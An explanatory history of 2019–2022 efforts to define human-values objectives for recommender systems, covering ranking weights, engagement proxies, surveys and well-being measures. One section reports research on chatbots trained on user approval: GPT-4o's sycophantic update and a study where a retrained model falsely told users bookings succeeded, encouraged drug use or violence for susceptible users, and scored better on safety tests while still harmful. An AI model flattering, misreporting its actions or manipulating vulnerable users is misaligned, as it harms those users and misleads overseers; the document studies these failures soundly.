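# Projects to Define Human-Values Objectives for Recommender Systems, 2019–2022

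## What recommender systems optimize, and who wanted to change it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually without a search query. Such systems choose the posts in social media feeds, the next video on YouTube, the order of stories in news apps and the songs in music playlists. The first ones date from the mid-1990s, when GroupLens helped readers of Usenet, the main discussion forum of the early internet, cope with more posts than anyone could read. GroupLens asked people to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted which others they would rate highly, according to *Beyond Engagement*, a report by the non-profit Partnership on AI on a workshop it held in September 2020. Netflix did much the same with star ratings. But most people would not keep rating things, so designers turned to what users did anyway, which was click, buy, share, comment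 and watch. Most large recommenders now predict this behaviour and put the items likely to produce the most of it at the top.

Between 2019 and 2022, a loose group of AI alignment researchers, fairness researchers, social scientists, platform employees and civil-society staff tried to define what these systems should optimize instead. Many of their proposals amount to changing a specific part of a ranking system.

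### From a pool of items to a feed

Commercial recommenders differ in detail but generally share four steps, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 22-author synthesis by Stray, Halevy and colleagues first released in 2022, describes. The first is moderation, in which human reviewers and software remove items that break the platform's rules before any user opens the app. When a user arrives, candidate generation cuts the remaining pool, which can run to billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit that person. This step is fast and imprecise, and designers tune it to include too many items rather than too few. Ranking then scores each candidate using dozens or hundreds of signals about the item, the user and the context, such as the time of day or the video now playing. Many systems finish with re-ranking, which compares the high-scoring items with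 one another, because scoring each item alone cannot account for the variety of the whole list.

Facebook (2021) gave figures for these steps in its News Feed. The system had more than 1,000 posts a day to rank for the average user, from the friends, groups and pages they were connected to. After checks for rule-breaking content, a lightweight model kept about 500 posts. A heavier neural network scored each of these separately, and a last pass applied rules such as not showing several videos in a row.

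Moderation can also limit a post's reach without removing it. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports from code that X, formerly Twitter, published in August 2026 that a filter keeps some posts out of recommendations to people who don't follow the author, while followers can still see them. Outsiders can check only part of this process because X withheld the systems that use Grok, its AI model, to predict whether a post might break the rules, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X said it withheld them because spammers would use the information.

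### The ranking function

Most of the personalization happens in the third step, and so does most of the dispute over goals. The ranking function is the formula that turns predictions about an item into its score. Facebook's version, with the subscripts trimmed, is a weighted sum:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is the predicted probability that a particular person will like, comment on or share a particular post at a given moment. Each w is a weight that sets how much that response counts towards the total. Machine-learning models produce the Ys from records of past behaviour. They cannot produce the weights in the same way, because no amount of click data can establish how many likes a comment is worth. Facebook said that it relied on surveys to set the weights, giving more weight to the actions that people described as meaningful.

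Suppose a feed has room for one more article. Item A has a teasing headline about an actor's kitchen, and item B is a plainly titled guide to renters' rights. The models predict that a certain user has a 0.30 chance of clicking on A, a 0.15 chance of clicking on B, and a 0.02 chance of sharing each. If a click has weight 1 and a share has weight 10, A scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 and B scores 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, so the feed shows A.

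Platforms rarely publish the weights they use. When Twitter released its own in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter stored the weights apart from the rest of the code because its engineers changed them so often, so any published set soon goes out of date. The weights X published on 13 August 2026, as Antipov lists them, included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for "Not interested" and −234 for a report.

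The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report wipes out 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to clarify this, explaining that a given viewer is on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. If a post has a like probability of p and a report probability of p/1000, the like term adds 0.5p to the score and the report term subtracts 0.234p, less than half as much. A response that people almost never give therefore needs a very large weight to have much influence on the score.

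The models behind the predictions have since changed a good deal. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, which covers an earlier release in January 2026, reports that engineers defined hundreds of input features by hand for the 2023 system, while its successor uses a single large neural network that learns from what users do. Both systems end by computing a weighted sum of predicted actions, so the 2019–2022 proposals to change what goes into that sum, and at what weight, still apply even though other parts of the systems are quite different.

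### Engagement, and why everyone relies on it

What these sums measure is usually called engagement, a word that the media and technology industries use loosely. Stray and colleagues define it as a set of user behaviours that arise in the normal course of using a platform and that are "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or other stakeholders (anyone else whom the system affects). Answering a survey question doesn't count as engagement, because it isn't part of normal use. The definition also requires only that somebody thinks the behaviour indicates value, and they may be mistaken.

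Advertising, which critics often blame for the reliance on engagement, is only part of the explanation. It does give a company a direct reason to want more of people's time, but services funded by subscriptions or philanthropy also rely on engagement, as does the BBC. The Partnership on AI offers a simpler reason, which is that no one uses a system that produces no engagement. Models also need a great deal of data to make a separate prediction for every user and every item, and behavioural data are many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey answers or the judgements of paid raters. Even a public broadcaster with no commercial motive would face this shortage of survey and rating data.

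### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Engagement is a measurable proxy for something that nobody can measure directly. Early news recommenders counted an article as valuable to the user if the user clicked on its headline. Turning an abstract idea into a repeatable measurement is called operationalization, and it nearly always leaves a gap between the two. In this case, the gap allows for clickbait, which gets clicks without being valuable to the user. In a 2021 account of its system, YouTube described a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise footage, but finds a man in his bedroom talking about the match. She goes back, clicks on another video, and finds another man talking, but a system that counts clicks records each click as a success.

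Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure changes its meaning once people use it as a target. With clickbait this happens in two ways. First, a ranker that searches thousands of candidates for the highest predicted click rate will find some excellent items, but it will also find the ones whose click rate most overstates their worth, because both kinds have high predicted rates. This happens even if no publisher is trying to game the ranker. Second, publishers notice which headlines get placed and write more like them, so a click becomes weaker evidence of interest than it was when the designers chose it as a measure. Stray and colleagues compare the effect to instructors teaching to the test once scores decide which students move up a year.

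Optimizing for a different behaviour changes the gap but does not close it. YouTube added watch time to its signals in 2012, yet a viewer who stays up late watching random videos and regrets it also adds hours of watch time.

The mismatch is clearer than the amount of harm it causes. Critics say engagement ranking spreads conspiracy theories, polarizes voters and feeds addiction, but Stray and colleagues find the evidence on polarization mixed. They cite one comparison in which Twitter's ranked timeline reduced how much politically extreme material people saw, relative to a randomly chosen group with a chronological feed. Even if the worst of the critics' claims are wrong, people click on things they would rather not have been shown, and that is enough reason to change the objective.

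### Predicted survey answers

One repair is to ask people. A platform shows a small fraction of its users a question about a particular item, such as whether a post was worth their time, and trains a model on the answers. The model then estimates how any user would answer about any item, including the great majority who never see the question. That estimate is a number between 0 and 1, just like the predicted chance of a click, so engineers can give it a weight and add it to the ranking function as one more term. (This is a separate use of surveys from the one above, where Facebook consulted them to decide how much a comment or a share should count.)

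Say the model predicts a 0.20 chance that the user in the example would call the kitchen story worth her time, and a 0.60 chance for the renters' guide. The predicted answer gets a weight of 0.5:

| | Click (weight 1) | Share (weight 10) | "Worth your time" (weight 0.5) | Score without survey | Score with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Item B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

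B now ranks first, although the weights on clicks and shares are unchanged. If the new weight is w, A scores 0.50 + 0.20w and B scores 0.35 + 0.60w, so B overtakes A only when w exceeds 0.375. A company could run the survey, train the model, announce that it listens to its users and still set w at 0.3, and this user would still see the kitchen first.

Large platforms use surveys to help rank content. Facebook announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) that its feed would favour links it predicted people would find worthwhile, and in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) it described tests of another question, about which posts people found inspirational. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still lists "worth your time" surveys among the inputs to its predictions. YouTube asks viewers for ratings of one to five stars and keeps some of them out of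 the training data so that its engineers can compare the model's predictions with the actual ratings. None of these companies has published how much weight its ranking system gives to surveys, so it is hard to judge how much they change what people see.

A predicted survey answer is also a proxy, because the model may predict the answer wrongly and the answer may not reflect what the person values. People don't use a platform in order to answer surveys, and those who do answer differ from those who don't. The wording of a question affects the replies, and some respondents give the answer that sounds respectable. Stray and colleagues nevertheless regard predicting survey answers as an emerging way to bring human values into ranking, provided that someone keeps checking the predictions against new replies.

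### What different communities wanted from the same feed

Better surveys would not settle every complaint. YouTube demotes videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though it notes that a viewer may be very satisfied with one. Viewers' own ratings can't justify that decision, and the communities interested in recommenders offered different justifications.

Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to do what their designers and users intend, given that nobody can specify the right action for every case in advance. They would attribute the problem with the feed above to a badly specified objective. The system did exactly what the formula rewarded, but the formula was wrong, so they would change its terms and weights.

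Fairness researchers would want to know who gains and who loses, which a good average does not show. If older people read more slowly, a formula that counts reading time will overestimate their satisfaction, and the system will keep serving them worse without anyone noticing. The people who make the items also have a claim to fair treatment. On a music service, the ranking determines which artists get heard, and the publisher of the renters' guide depends on ranking in the same way.

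For those who came from well-being research, largely psychologists and social scientists, a single item is too small a unit to assess. Their standard survey question is about how satisfied someone is with life as a whole, and governments already use such measures in making policy. These researchers would look at how months of such a feed affect a person. The kitchen story might do rather well by that standard, since people need entertainment and very few would feel better for reading mostly about tenancy law.

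Platforms use "integrity" to mean the work of finding and limiting content that breaks their rules, from copyright infringement to misinformation. An integrity team would first check whether the story about the actor is true. If it were false and harmful, the team would remove it or rank it lower, regardless of its score.

Human-rights specialists think in terms of obligations, which a platform must meet even when its users are satisfied. They worry that the integrity team's removals may restrict freedom of expression and that the platform's predictions may invade privacy. A platform that knows a user needs advice on renting may have inferred that she is about to lose her home. Stray and colleagues give the example of a disease, where an early inference could help the person but still be one the platform should not make.

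These demands overlap, and some conflict. The synthesis treated all the frameworks as concerned with values, which it defined as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". It did not try to reconcile the frameworks.

Two organisations recur in this history. The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a global non-profit with roughly 100 member organisations from universities, civil society, industry and the media. PAI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* discloses that Facebook and Google were among its funders. PAI could therefore bring people who ran recommenders together with their critics, but it also depended on some of the companies under discussion. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is an alignment research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Jonathan Stray wrote about metrics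 for PAI and became the first author of the synthesis, which lists CHAI as his affiliation.

Until then, alignment and fairness researchers had mostly worked apart, although both arguably studied AI systems that pursue the wrong thing. This was probably because they had different systems in mind. Alignment researchers typically studied artificial general intelligence, a future machine able to do most of what people can do, and worried mainly that a powerful system would take a badly stated goal literally. Fairness researchers studied software already in use and the groups it was treating badly. Recommender systems gave the two fields a common subject, because billions of people used them and they had explicit goals that somebody had written down.

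## The 2019 argument for aligning recommender systems

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 May 2019, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued that alignment researchers should work on recommender systems. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and working time do the most good, and its members call a problem that deserves such investment a cause area. Vendrov and Nixon considered recommender alignment one of the best cause areas available. Their case rested partly on the problem of bad feeds, but mainly on the premise that learning to align recommenders would teach people things that also apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many in the movement considered a far more pressing problem.

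### A definition built around the user

Vendrov and Nixon used "alignment" to mean any work that makes widely used recommenders fit their users' values better. They had three improvements in mind. A better-aligned system would rely less on what users do in the moment and more on what they would want if they had more information and time to think, which Vendrov and Nixon called extrapolated volition. It would take less effort to supervise. Facebook already let people rank particular friends higher, but managing such settings took so much thought that almost nobody did it. A better-aligned system would also be less likely to show someone traumatizing or extremely manipulative material.

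The definition covers only the user and leaves out the people being ranked, such as musicians on a streaming service. One commenter on the essay pointed to a growing body of research on fair ranking that focuses on ranked people, such as job applicants on a hiring site.

The examples are more concrete than the definition. A recommender could detect text that predictably makes people angry and filter it out, perhaps by adding a term with a negative weight to the ranking function described above. Users could describe a long-term goal, such as getting fit, in ordinary language, and the system would adjust its recommendations slightly to make success more likely. The service could also send users a monthly summary of how they had split their time between politics, sports, entertainment and education, and let them set the split they prefer. That last idea would probably belong in re-ranking. Vendrov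 and Nixon did not go into such details. When a commenter asked what research they were proposing, Vendrov answered that there were many plausible solutions and that they wanted collaborators to help choose among them. Both men later worked with Jonathan Stray and two others on *What are you optimizing for?* (2021).

### Five shared problems

Vendrov and Nixon expected recommenders and AGI to share five technical problems. They thought recommenders were the better place to work on them, because researchers can soon learn whether a method works once it is deployed to millions of users.

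A system is robust if it does not fail catastrophically on inputs that nobody foresaw or that an adversary chose. Developers can test for this by hiring a red team to attack their own system. But Facebook, Google Search and Twitter already face adversaries with far more resources than any realistic red team, including intelligence agencies trying to sway elections and companies trying to push their sites up the rankings.

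Vendrov and Nixon also wanted machines to learn people's values from language. People can give a machine more information per second by speaking or writing than in any other way, and nearly everyone can do at least one of the two. More speculatively, they suggested that people pick up values partly from stories, holy books and moral claims, so language might represent those values unusually well.

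Good human feedback is scarce, and may remain so for AGI. Semi-supervised learning combines a few carefully made labels with a large amount of unlabelled data, and in active learning the system helps select the examples that people should label. Predicted survey answers, described above, also address this shortage. Researchers often tested such methods in toy grid worlds or on simulated robots, which lack what recommenders have: millions of users with goals as vague as spending more time with friends.

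A safe system may also need to explain its choices accurately and ask users what they really want. Recommenders that people can talk to would be a natural place to try this.

The remaining problem is that some alignment proposals depend on combining the judgements of many human supervisors, and will fail if those judgements are biased in ways nobody has studied. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had argued that AI safety therefore needed social scientists. Vendrov and Nixon agreed and argued that it also needed product designers, because recommender companies hold the largest records of real human decisions and constantly experiment with reviews, ratings and votes.

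### From viewing hours to life years

Vendrov and Nixon thought that companies had not built aligned recommenders, despite their expected usefulness, because the research was too hard and risky for any one company to fund and much of the benefit would go to others. They compared it with AlexNet, the system that popularized image recognition with deep neural networks. Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet but invested heavily once it worked. They argued that companies would likewise invest in aligned recommenders once somebody showed that alignment was practical and profitable. On this view, aligned recommenders are inevitable, and extra research can only make them arrive sooner.

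In their most hopeful case, a single paper that took one to three person-years would bring wide adoption five years closer. In their worst case, the companies were already spending enough and any additional money would be wasted. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 people working for 3 to 5 years could bring adoption three years closer. They gave about a 30% chance that their whole model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

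Vendrov and Nixon then estimated how many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are lost for each year of delay. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts for less. They cited usage of about 1 billion hours a day for Facebook in 2017, more than 1 billion for YouTube in 2019 and 140 million for Netflix in 2017. These add up to about 2.14 billion, but they used 2.4 billion, which they called a reasonably conservative order-of-magnitude estimate.

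| Step | With 2.4 billion hours | With 2.14 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use per day | 2.4 billion | 2.14 billion |
| Divide by 24: people using the services at any moment, and so user-years per year | 100 million | 89 million |
| Take 1% as the loss from poor alignment | 1 million QALYs a year | 890,000 QALYs a year |

The discrepancy hardly matters, because the 1% is much less well supported. It is Vendrov and Nixon's estimate of how much better people would feel while using an aligned service, and they offered no measurement for it, saying only that it seemed conservative. They thought the annual loss could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. Treating a 1% difference in how people feel as 1% of a healthy year is another big assumption, and one admiring commenter noted how hard it is to compare QALYs from better articles with QALYs from preventing malaria.

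Vendrov and Nixon did not multiply their median guess of three years by this loss of 1 million QALYs a year, but the result, 3 million QALYs, explains the appeal of the idea. The work would take 30 to 150 person-years, so each person-year would gain at least 20,000 QALYs. If the loss is a hundred times smaller, that minimum falls to 200, and in the worst case it is zero.

To estimate the benefit to AGI alignment, Vendrov and Nixon borrowed two figures from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the same movement. It had put the scale of AI risk at 3 billion QALYs a year and estimated that doubling the effort on it would reduce the risk by about 1%. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the AGI alignment problem, though they could imagine worlds in which the true figure was 0.1% or 90%. Their guess gave a reduction in risk of 0.01–0.1%. On 80,000 Hours'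 logarithmic scale for the importance of problems, they scored this benefit at 23 to 26 and the direct benefit to users at 20 to 23. But 0.01–0.1% of 3 billion is 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, which is about the same size as the direct benefit. Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

### Doubts, objections and a correction

Vendrov and Nixon acknowledged that success might backfire. If the AI systems that most influence people's lives seemed kind and reliable, the public might lose its healthy scepticism and hand more decisions to AI, even though the methods that worked on recommenders might fail on more capable systems. A company could also use the same technology to increase anger or bury criticism of itself. Partial alignment could be more harmful than it appears, because a feed that suppresses anger would also suppress warranted anger, such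 as the reaction to a genocide or to the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

The most persistent critic in the comments was Rohin Shah, an AGI safety researcher at DeepMind with a doctorate from CHAI. The essay had opened by blaming recommenders for harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization, and Shah went through the four links it cited as evidence. Two were news articles, which he disregarded. The third was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth did discuss reduced cognitive capacity, but it was about phones, and he asked why email was not equally likely to be the cause.

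Shah's next objection, which is harder to answer, was that someone who has not identified a specific problem cannot know whether a change will help or hurt, and that the scale of recommenders also magnifies mistakes. Vendrov replied that some changes would very probably do good whether or not recommenders were causing harm. He named optimizing for people's considered judgements after the fact, letting users give instructions in natural language, and opening the systems to researchers. Shah described ways these could go wrong. A model trained on too few considered judgements might give something terrible a high score because its training data contained nothing similar. Judgements from an unrepresentative group might push the system away from mindless fun and spoil it for people who wanted that. People might use a language interface to collect evidence that their political opponents are awful.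 Shah claimed only that nobody could tell whether these outcomes were likely.

Shah also rejected the claim that work on recommenders would carry over to AGI. He argued that anyone motivated by AGI should work on it directly, especially since the skills are much the same. In a separate note on the Alignment Forum, Shah wrote that alignment is mainly about systems that act deliberately and make plans in new situations, and that recommenders do neither. Vendrov called this the real crux of the disagreement. A small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward, and he believed these systems could carry out complex new sequences of actions. Shah thought most of them were better described as repeating what had worked in the past.

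An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender had a more practical difficulty: he did not know what "aligned" meant. People would rather have Netflix's recommendations than random ones, so in that basic sense the system was already aligned, and without a measure nobody could tell whether it was improving. Asking users is hard because few of them rate anything. If Netflix served the uplifting documentaries people say they want and more of them cancelled, it would still be unclear what they had really wanted. Other commenters suggested surveys, or a minimal test that a recommender could fail, which was whether its existence leaves the user better off. The commenter who proposed this test had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they kept him watching longer than he wanted.

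One commenter on the essay called the whole issue political, arguing that the algorithms were already doing what their owners intended. Vendrov believed that most companies would optimize for alignment with what users value, even at some cost in short-term revenue, if they had a robust and well-validated measure of it. If he was right, the lack of such a measure was the main obstacle, and the essay did not provide one.

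Vendrov wrote that over the previous year he had come to agree with Shah about the evidence of harm. On 18 October 2021, a note was added to the essay conceding that this evidence was "quite weak and speculative" and adding that the main argument did not strongly depend on it. That is true of the carry-over argument, which would hold even if every feed were harmless. The estimate of a million QALYs a year is less secure. It assumes that better recommenders would make people's hours 1% better, even if current ones harm no one, and the correction left the 1% figure without support.

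### The carry-over claim after language models

Because the problem remains unsolved, nobody can check whether recommender work solved 1–10% of it. A fairer test became possible when companies began training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on user approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) compares this training with that of recommenders. Developers can deploy a chatbot, collect feedback and retrain it, or train it on simulated users. Both methods are standard for recommenders, and both industries have similar incentives to maximize user satisfaction.

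OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the GPT-4o model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models by rating their responses on several reward signals. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how a model behaves, much as a ranking function depends on its weights. The update, completed on 25 April 2025, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

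A thumbs-up on an agreeable answer is much like a click on a good headline, and recommender engineers had dealt with misleading clicks for years. OpenAI had also discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results and later called that the wrong decision. Vendrov and Nixon were right that recommender systems and chatbots share this problem, but the recommender industry's experience with it did not prevent OpenAI's mistake.

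Williams and colleagues found harmful behavior beyond flattery when they repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, on the approval of users simulated by other language models. When a booking tool failed, the retrained model told users that their booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use or violence if the user wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from cues about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. No real people took part, so the results show what this kind of training can produce but are weak evidence of how often it happens.

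They do weaken Shah's objection. The harmful behaviour emerged with a training horizon of only one or two conversational turns, so a system can manipulate people without planning far ahead. They also support some of the essay's own worries. Mixing standard safety data into the training barely reduced the harm in therapy-like conversations, yet it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data stopped the false booking reports, but the retrained model instead steered users away from booking at all. This is close to the harder-to-detect failure that Vendrov and Nixon feared from partial alignment.

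There is some direct evidence of carry-over from research on recommenders. Williams and colleagues cite earlier studies, including work by Carroll, that had already demonstrated the incentive to influence users to get better feedback. Their work drew on that diagnosis and involved at least one researcher who already knew it.

Solutions have also passed from general-purpose AI to recommender systems. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built something close to the conversational recommender that Vendrov and Nixon had imagined. A user types a request such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine", and the system adds a weighted term to the ranking function, much as a platform would with predicted survey answers. The term is the user's predicted satisfaction with an item, given the request. Asking a language model to judge every item would be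 far too slow, so Carroll and colleagues had one judge 220,000 simulated examples in advance and trained smaller models to approximate its answers. Each new request then needs only one quick computation. In their experiments, they ranked films once by predicted behaviour and once by fit with the request, then combined the two rankings, which worked better than adding the raw scores. In a small trial limited to films, nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd reported more control and satisfaction than with ordinary filters, and engagement did not fall. The system's understanding of language came from general-purpose models, whereas Vendrov and Nixon had hoped that recommenders would help AI acquire it.

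The Netflix engineer's question applies unchanged to ChatGPT. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is close to the considered judgements that Vendrov wanted recommenders to optimize. By August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said it cared less about clicks and time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits count as engagement under the definition given earlier, and The Decoder, summarizing New York Times reporting, says daily and weekly return rates have become ChatGPT's key measures of success.

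Sycophancy is also hard to measure directly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists tests that measure quite different things, from how often a model repeats a user's preferred answer to how quickly it abandons a position under pressure. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, examined tests that treat validation and positivity as warning signs. On a popular set of moral-advice questions, they found that the answers classified as more sycophantic were also more receptive, meaning they had qualities known to help people talk across disagreements. A company that trained its chatbot to score well on such a test might remove some of the courtesy along with the flattery.

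## Well-being measures as goals for Facebook and YouTube

Vendrov had predicted that companies would optimize for what users value once they had a well-validated measure of it. Jonathan Stray thought governments' well-being surveys already came close to providing one. In a post for the Partnership on AI on 15 April 2020, he proposed that technology companies use them too. That November, he argued in the journal article *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) that companies running large optimizing systems may be able to manage the harm these systems do to communities by monitoring established well-being measures.

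For the standard question, people rate their satisfaction with life as a whole on a scale from 0 to 10. Passing moods have little effect on the answers, the question works similarly across countries, and it fits the way people make major decisions. Stray also wanted broader measures. His main example, the OECD's Better Life Index, combines life satisfaction with measures such as air pollution, voter turnout and whether people feel safe walking alone at night.

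Community well-being is more than the sum of individual scores. A feed could please every user and still make local politics worse for everyone in a town, including people who never open the app. Stray doubted that better user controls would be enough, because most people leave settings alone and choices that suit each person can add up to a bad result for the group.

### From a survey question to a formula

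Recommender systems cannot rank posts by life satisfaction itself, because people rarely answer surveys about it and their answers depend far more on health, work and family than on any one post. Stray's Partnership on AI post therefore proposed using a proxy. The company first picks a well-being measure, ideally with the people affected. It then looks for a proxy that it can collect, that covers only people the system affects, and that a model can estimate for a feed before anyone sees it. Managers judge the product team by this proxy.

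The team may then add the proxy to the ranking function as another weighted term. The team may also make changes that weighting can't achieve, such as offering a chronological feed. After that, the company has to keep checking whether the measure still suits its purpose, and change it if people learn to game it or it causes new harm.

In the article, Stray added a first step, in which the company decides which community it is trying to help. That community sometimes shouldn't be defined as the company's users, since a navigation app that sends cars down a quiet street affects residents who may never use it. He also asked for openness throughout, because people cannot take part in decisions they don't know about. He left open how a company would consult a billion people. The closest precedent he found was WeBuildAI, a project with a non-profit that delivers donated food. Its researchers helped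 the people involved, including volunteer drivers and local charities, build models of their own preferences, for instance about driving time and neighbourhood poverty. The software then ranked possible deliveries according to each model and chose between them by a vote.

Stray expected some readers to dislike the idea of a company managing how people feel. In the Partnership on AI post, he replied that large-scale optimization was already happening, so ignoring its effects would also be a mistake.

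### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Stray's first case was Facebook's January 2018 change to its News Feed. A month earlier, two of the company's researchers had written that the effect of social media on well-being depends on how people use it. They said that talking with friends can help, while watching others without interacting may make people feel worse. They cited an academic review by Verduyn and colleagues, who linked passive use to envy. Verduyn and colleagues were more cautious about active use, explaining how it seems to help when it does.

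Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, then drew on the research findings to give his product teams a new goal. They were to help people have more "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) instead of helping them find relevant content. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, said that the ranking system would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up.

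Facebook's definition of "meaningful" was harder to establish. The fullest public account Stray could find was a call with investors, in which Facebook said it asked a panel of thousands of people what they had found meaningful, on and off the platform. He inferred that a model was trained on these answers, much as with the "worth your time" surveys described earlier.

Facebook published almost nothing about results. On the same call, it estimated that changes to video had reduced time spent by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. (This implies a total of about 1 billion hours a day, which matches the figure Vendrov and Nixon cited.) Stray interpreted the drop as a sign that the new objective had real influence. But the drop came from changes to video in the quarter before the News Feed change, so it cannot show what that change did. Time spent is also a measure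 of engagement, and it can fall without people feeling better.

### YouTube, from watch time to satisfaction

YouTube's older goal, watch time, was based on a theory about viewers' happiness. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, had urged the company's leaders to pursue "Watch time, and only watch time". He told the investor John Doerr, in an interview that Stray quotes, that viewers are by definition happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. The company set a target of a billion hours a day. Its engineers looked for changes that added as little as 0.2% to watch time, and in 2016 they found around 150. If each had added exactly 0.2%, together they would have raised watch time by about 35% (1.002¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.35).

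Goodrow's definition did not account for viewers who watch longer and end up worse off. Stray cites television research by Frey and colleagues, who found that people with limited control over their viewing watch more than they consider best and have lower well-being as a result.

YouTube accepted some loss of watch time when it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a cooking pot. After three weeks, the policy had reduced watch time by half a percent. After three months, watch time in the affected group had recovered and then risen, which Goodrow attributed to people seeking out more satisfying videos. Stray took this as evidence that a company can give up engagement in the short term without losing it permanently, although it is a single example that YouTube chose to share.

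From about 2015, YouTube also asked viewers whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations and used their answers to adjust the system. A 2019 paper by YouTube engineers, Zhao and colleagues, divided the system's goals into engagement, which included clicks and the degree of engagement with a video, and satisfaction, which included likes and ratings of a recommendation. Because a like is ordinary behaviour on the site, part of the satisfaction objective was still engagement under the definition used earlier.

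Stray treated satisfaction as roughly equivalent to well-being for the sake of argument, but noted that YouTube had never said so. His examples show that the two can differ greatly. Someone who learns a useful skill from a how-to video and someone who gets drawn into violent politics may both be satisfied with what they watched.

### IEEE 7010 and the comparison with non-users

His main complaint about both companies was that they had not reported consulting the people they meant to benefit or published what happened to those people's well-being. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that writes technical standards, had just issued a method for assessing how AI systems affect human well-being, the 96-page IEEE 7010 (March 2020). It is a voluntary "recommended practice". Schiff, Ayesh and their two colleagues (2020), who had all served on the working group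 that wrote it, describe this status in their paper *IEEE 7010* as firmer than a guide and less strict than a full standard.

IEEE 7010 sets out five activities. An organization identifies the people its system might affect and interviews some of them. It picks suitable indicators from twelve domains, including health, work, community, government and satisfaction with life, and assembles them into a dashboard. It collects data, uses the analysis to improve the system, then repeats the process. The indicators come from established surveys and statistics, so engineers don't have to define a good life themselves. An organization may adapt an indicator, for example when a national statistic is too coarse for a product with few users.

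In the data-collection stage, the organization measures users and a statistically similar population before people start using the system, and measures them again later. Stray recognized this as a difference-in-differences design, which economists use to estimate the effect of a policy. The estimate is the change among users minus the change among non-users. Suppose a platform revises its ranking and asks both groups the life-satisfaction question a year apart:

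| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6.8 | 7.0 | +0.2 |
| Non-users | 6.9 | 7.2 | +0.3 |
| Estimated effect | | | −0.1 |

A company that surveyed only its users would report a 0.2 gain in well-being. The comparison suggests that something else, perhaps a better economy, raised everyone's well-being by 0.3 and that the new ranking lowered users' well-being by 0.1.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new ranking. This may be false, because people choose whether to use a platform. The subtraction removes a constant difference between the groups, but not a difference in their trends. If many users are students who graduated into a poor job market that year, for example, their satisfaction might have risen by only 0.1 with the old ranking. The true effect would then be 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1, and the table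 would have the wrong sign.

Departures cause a similar problem. If the unhappiest tenth of users, averaging 5.0, close their accounts before the second survey, the average of those who remain rises from 6.8 to (6.8 − 0.5)/0.9 = 7.0. The whole gain in the table could therefore appear even if no one felt better. Surveying the same people both times, including those who leave, would avoid this. New Zealand's Social Wellbeing Agency handles selection differently, by comparing people surveyed shortly before an experience with others surveyed shortly after it, so that both groups consist of people who have the experience. That works less well for a ranking change, which reaches every user at about the same time, because its effects are hard to separate from those of current events.

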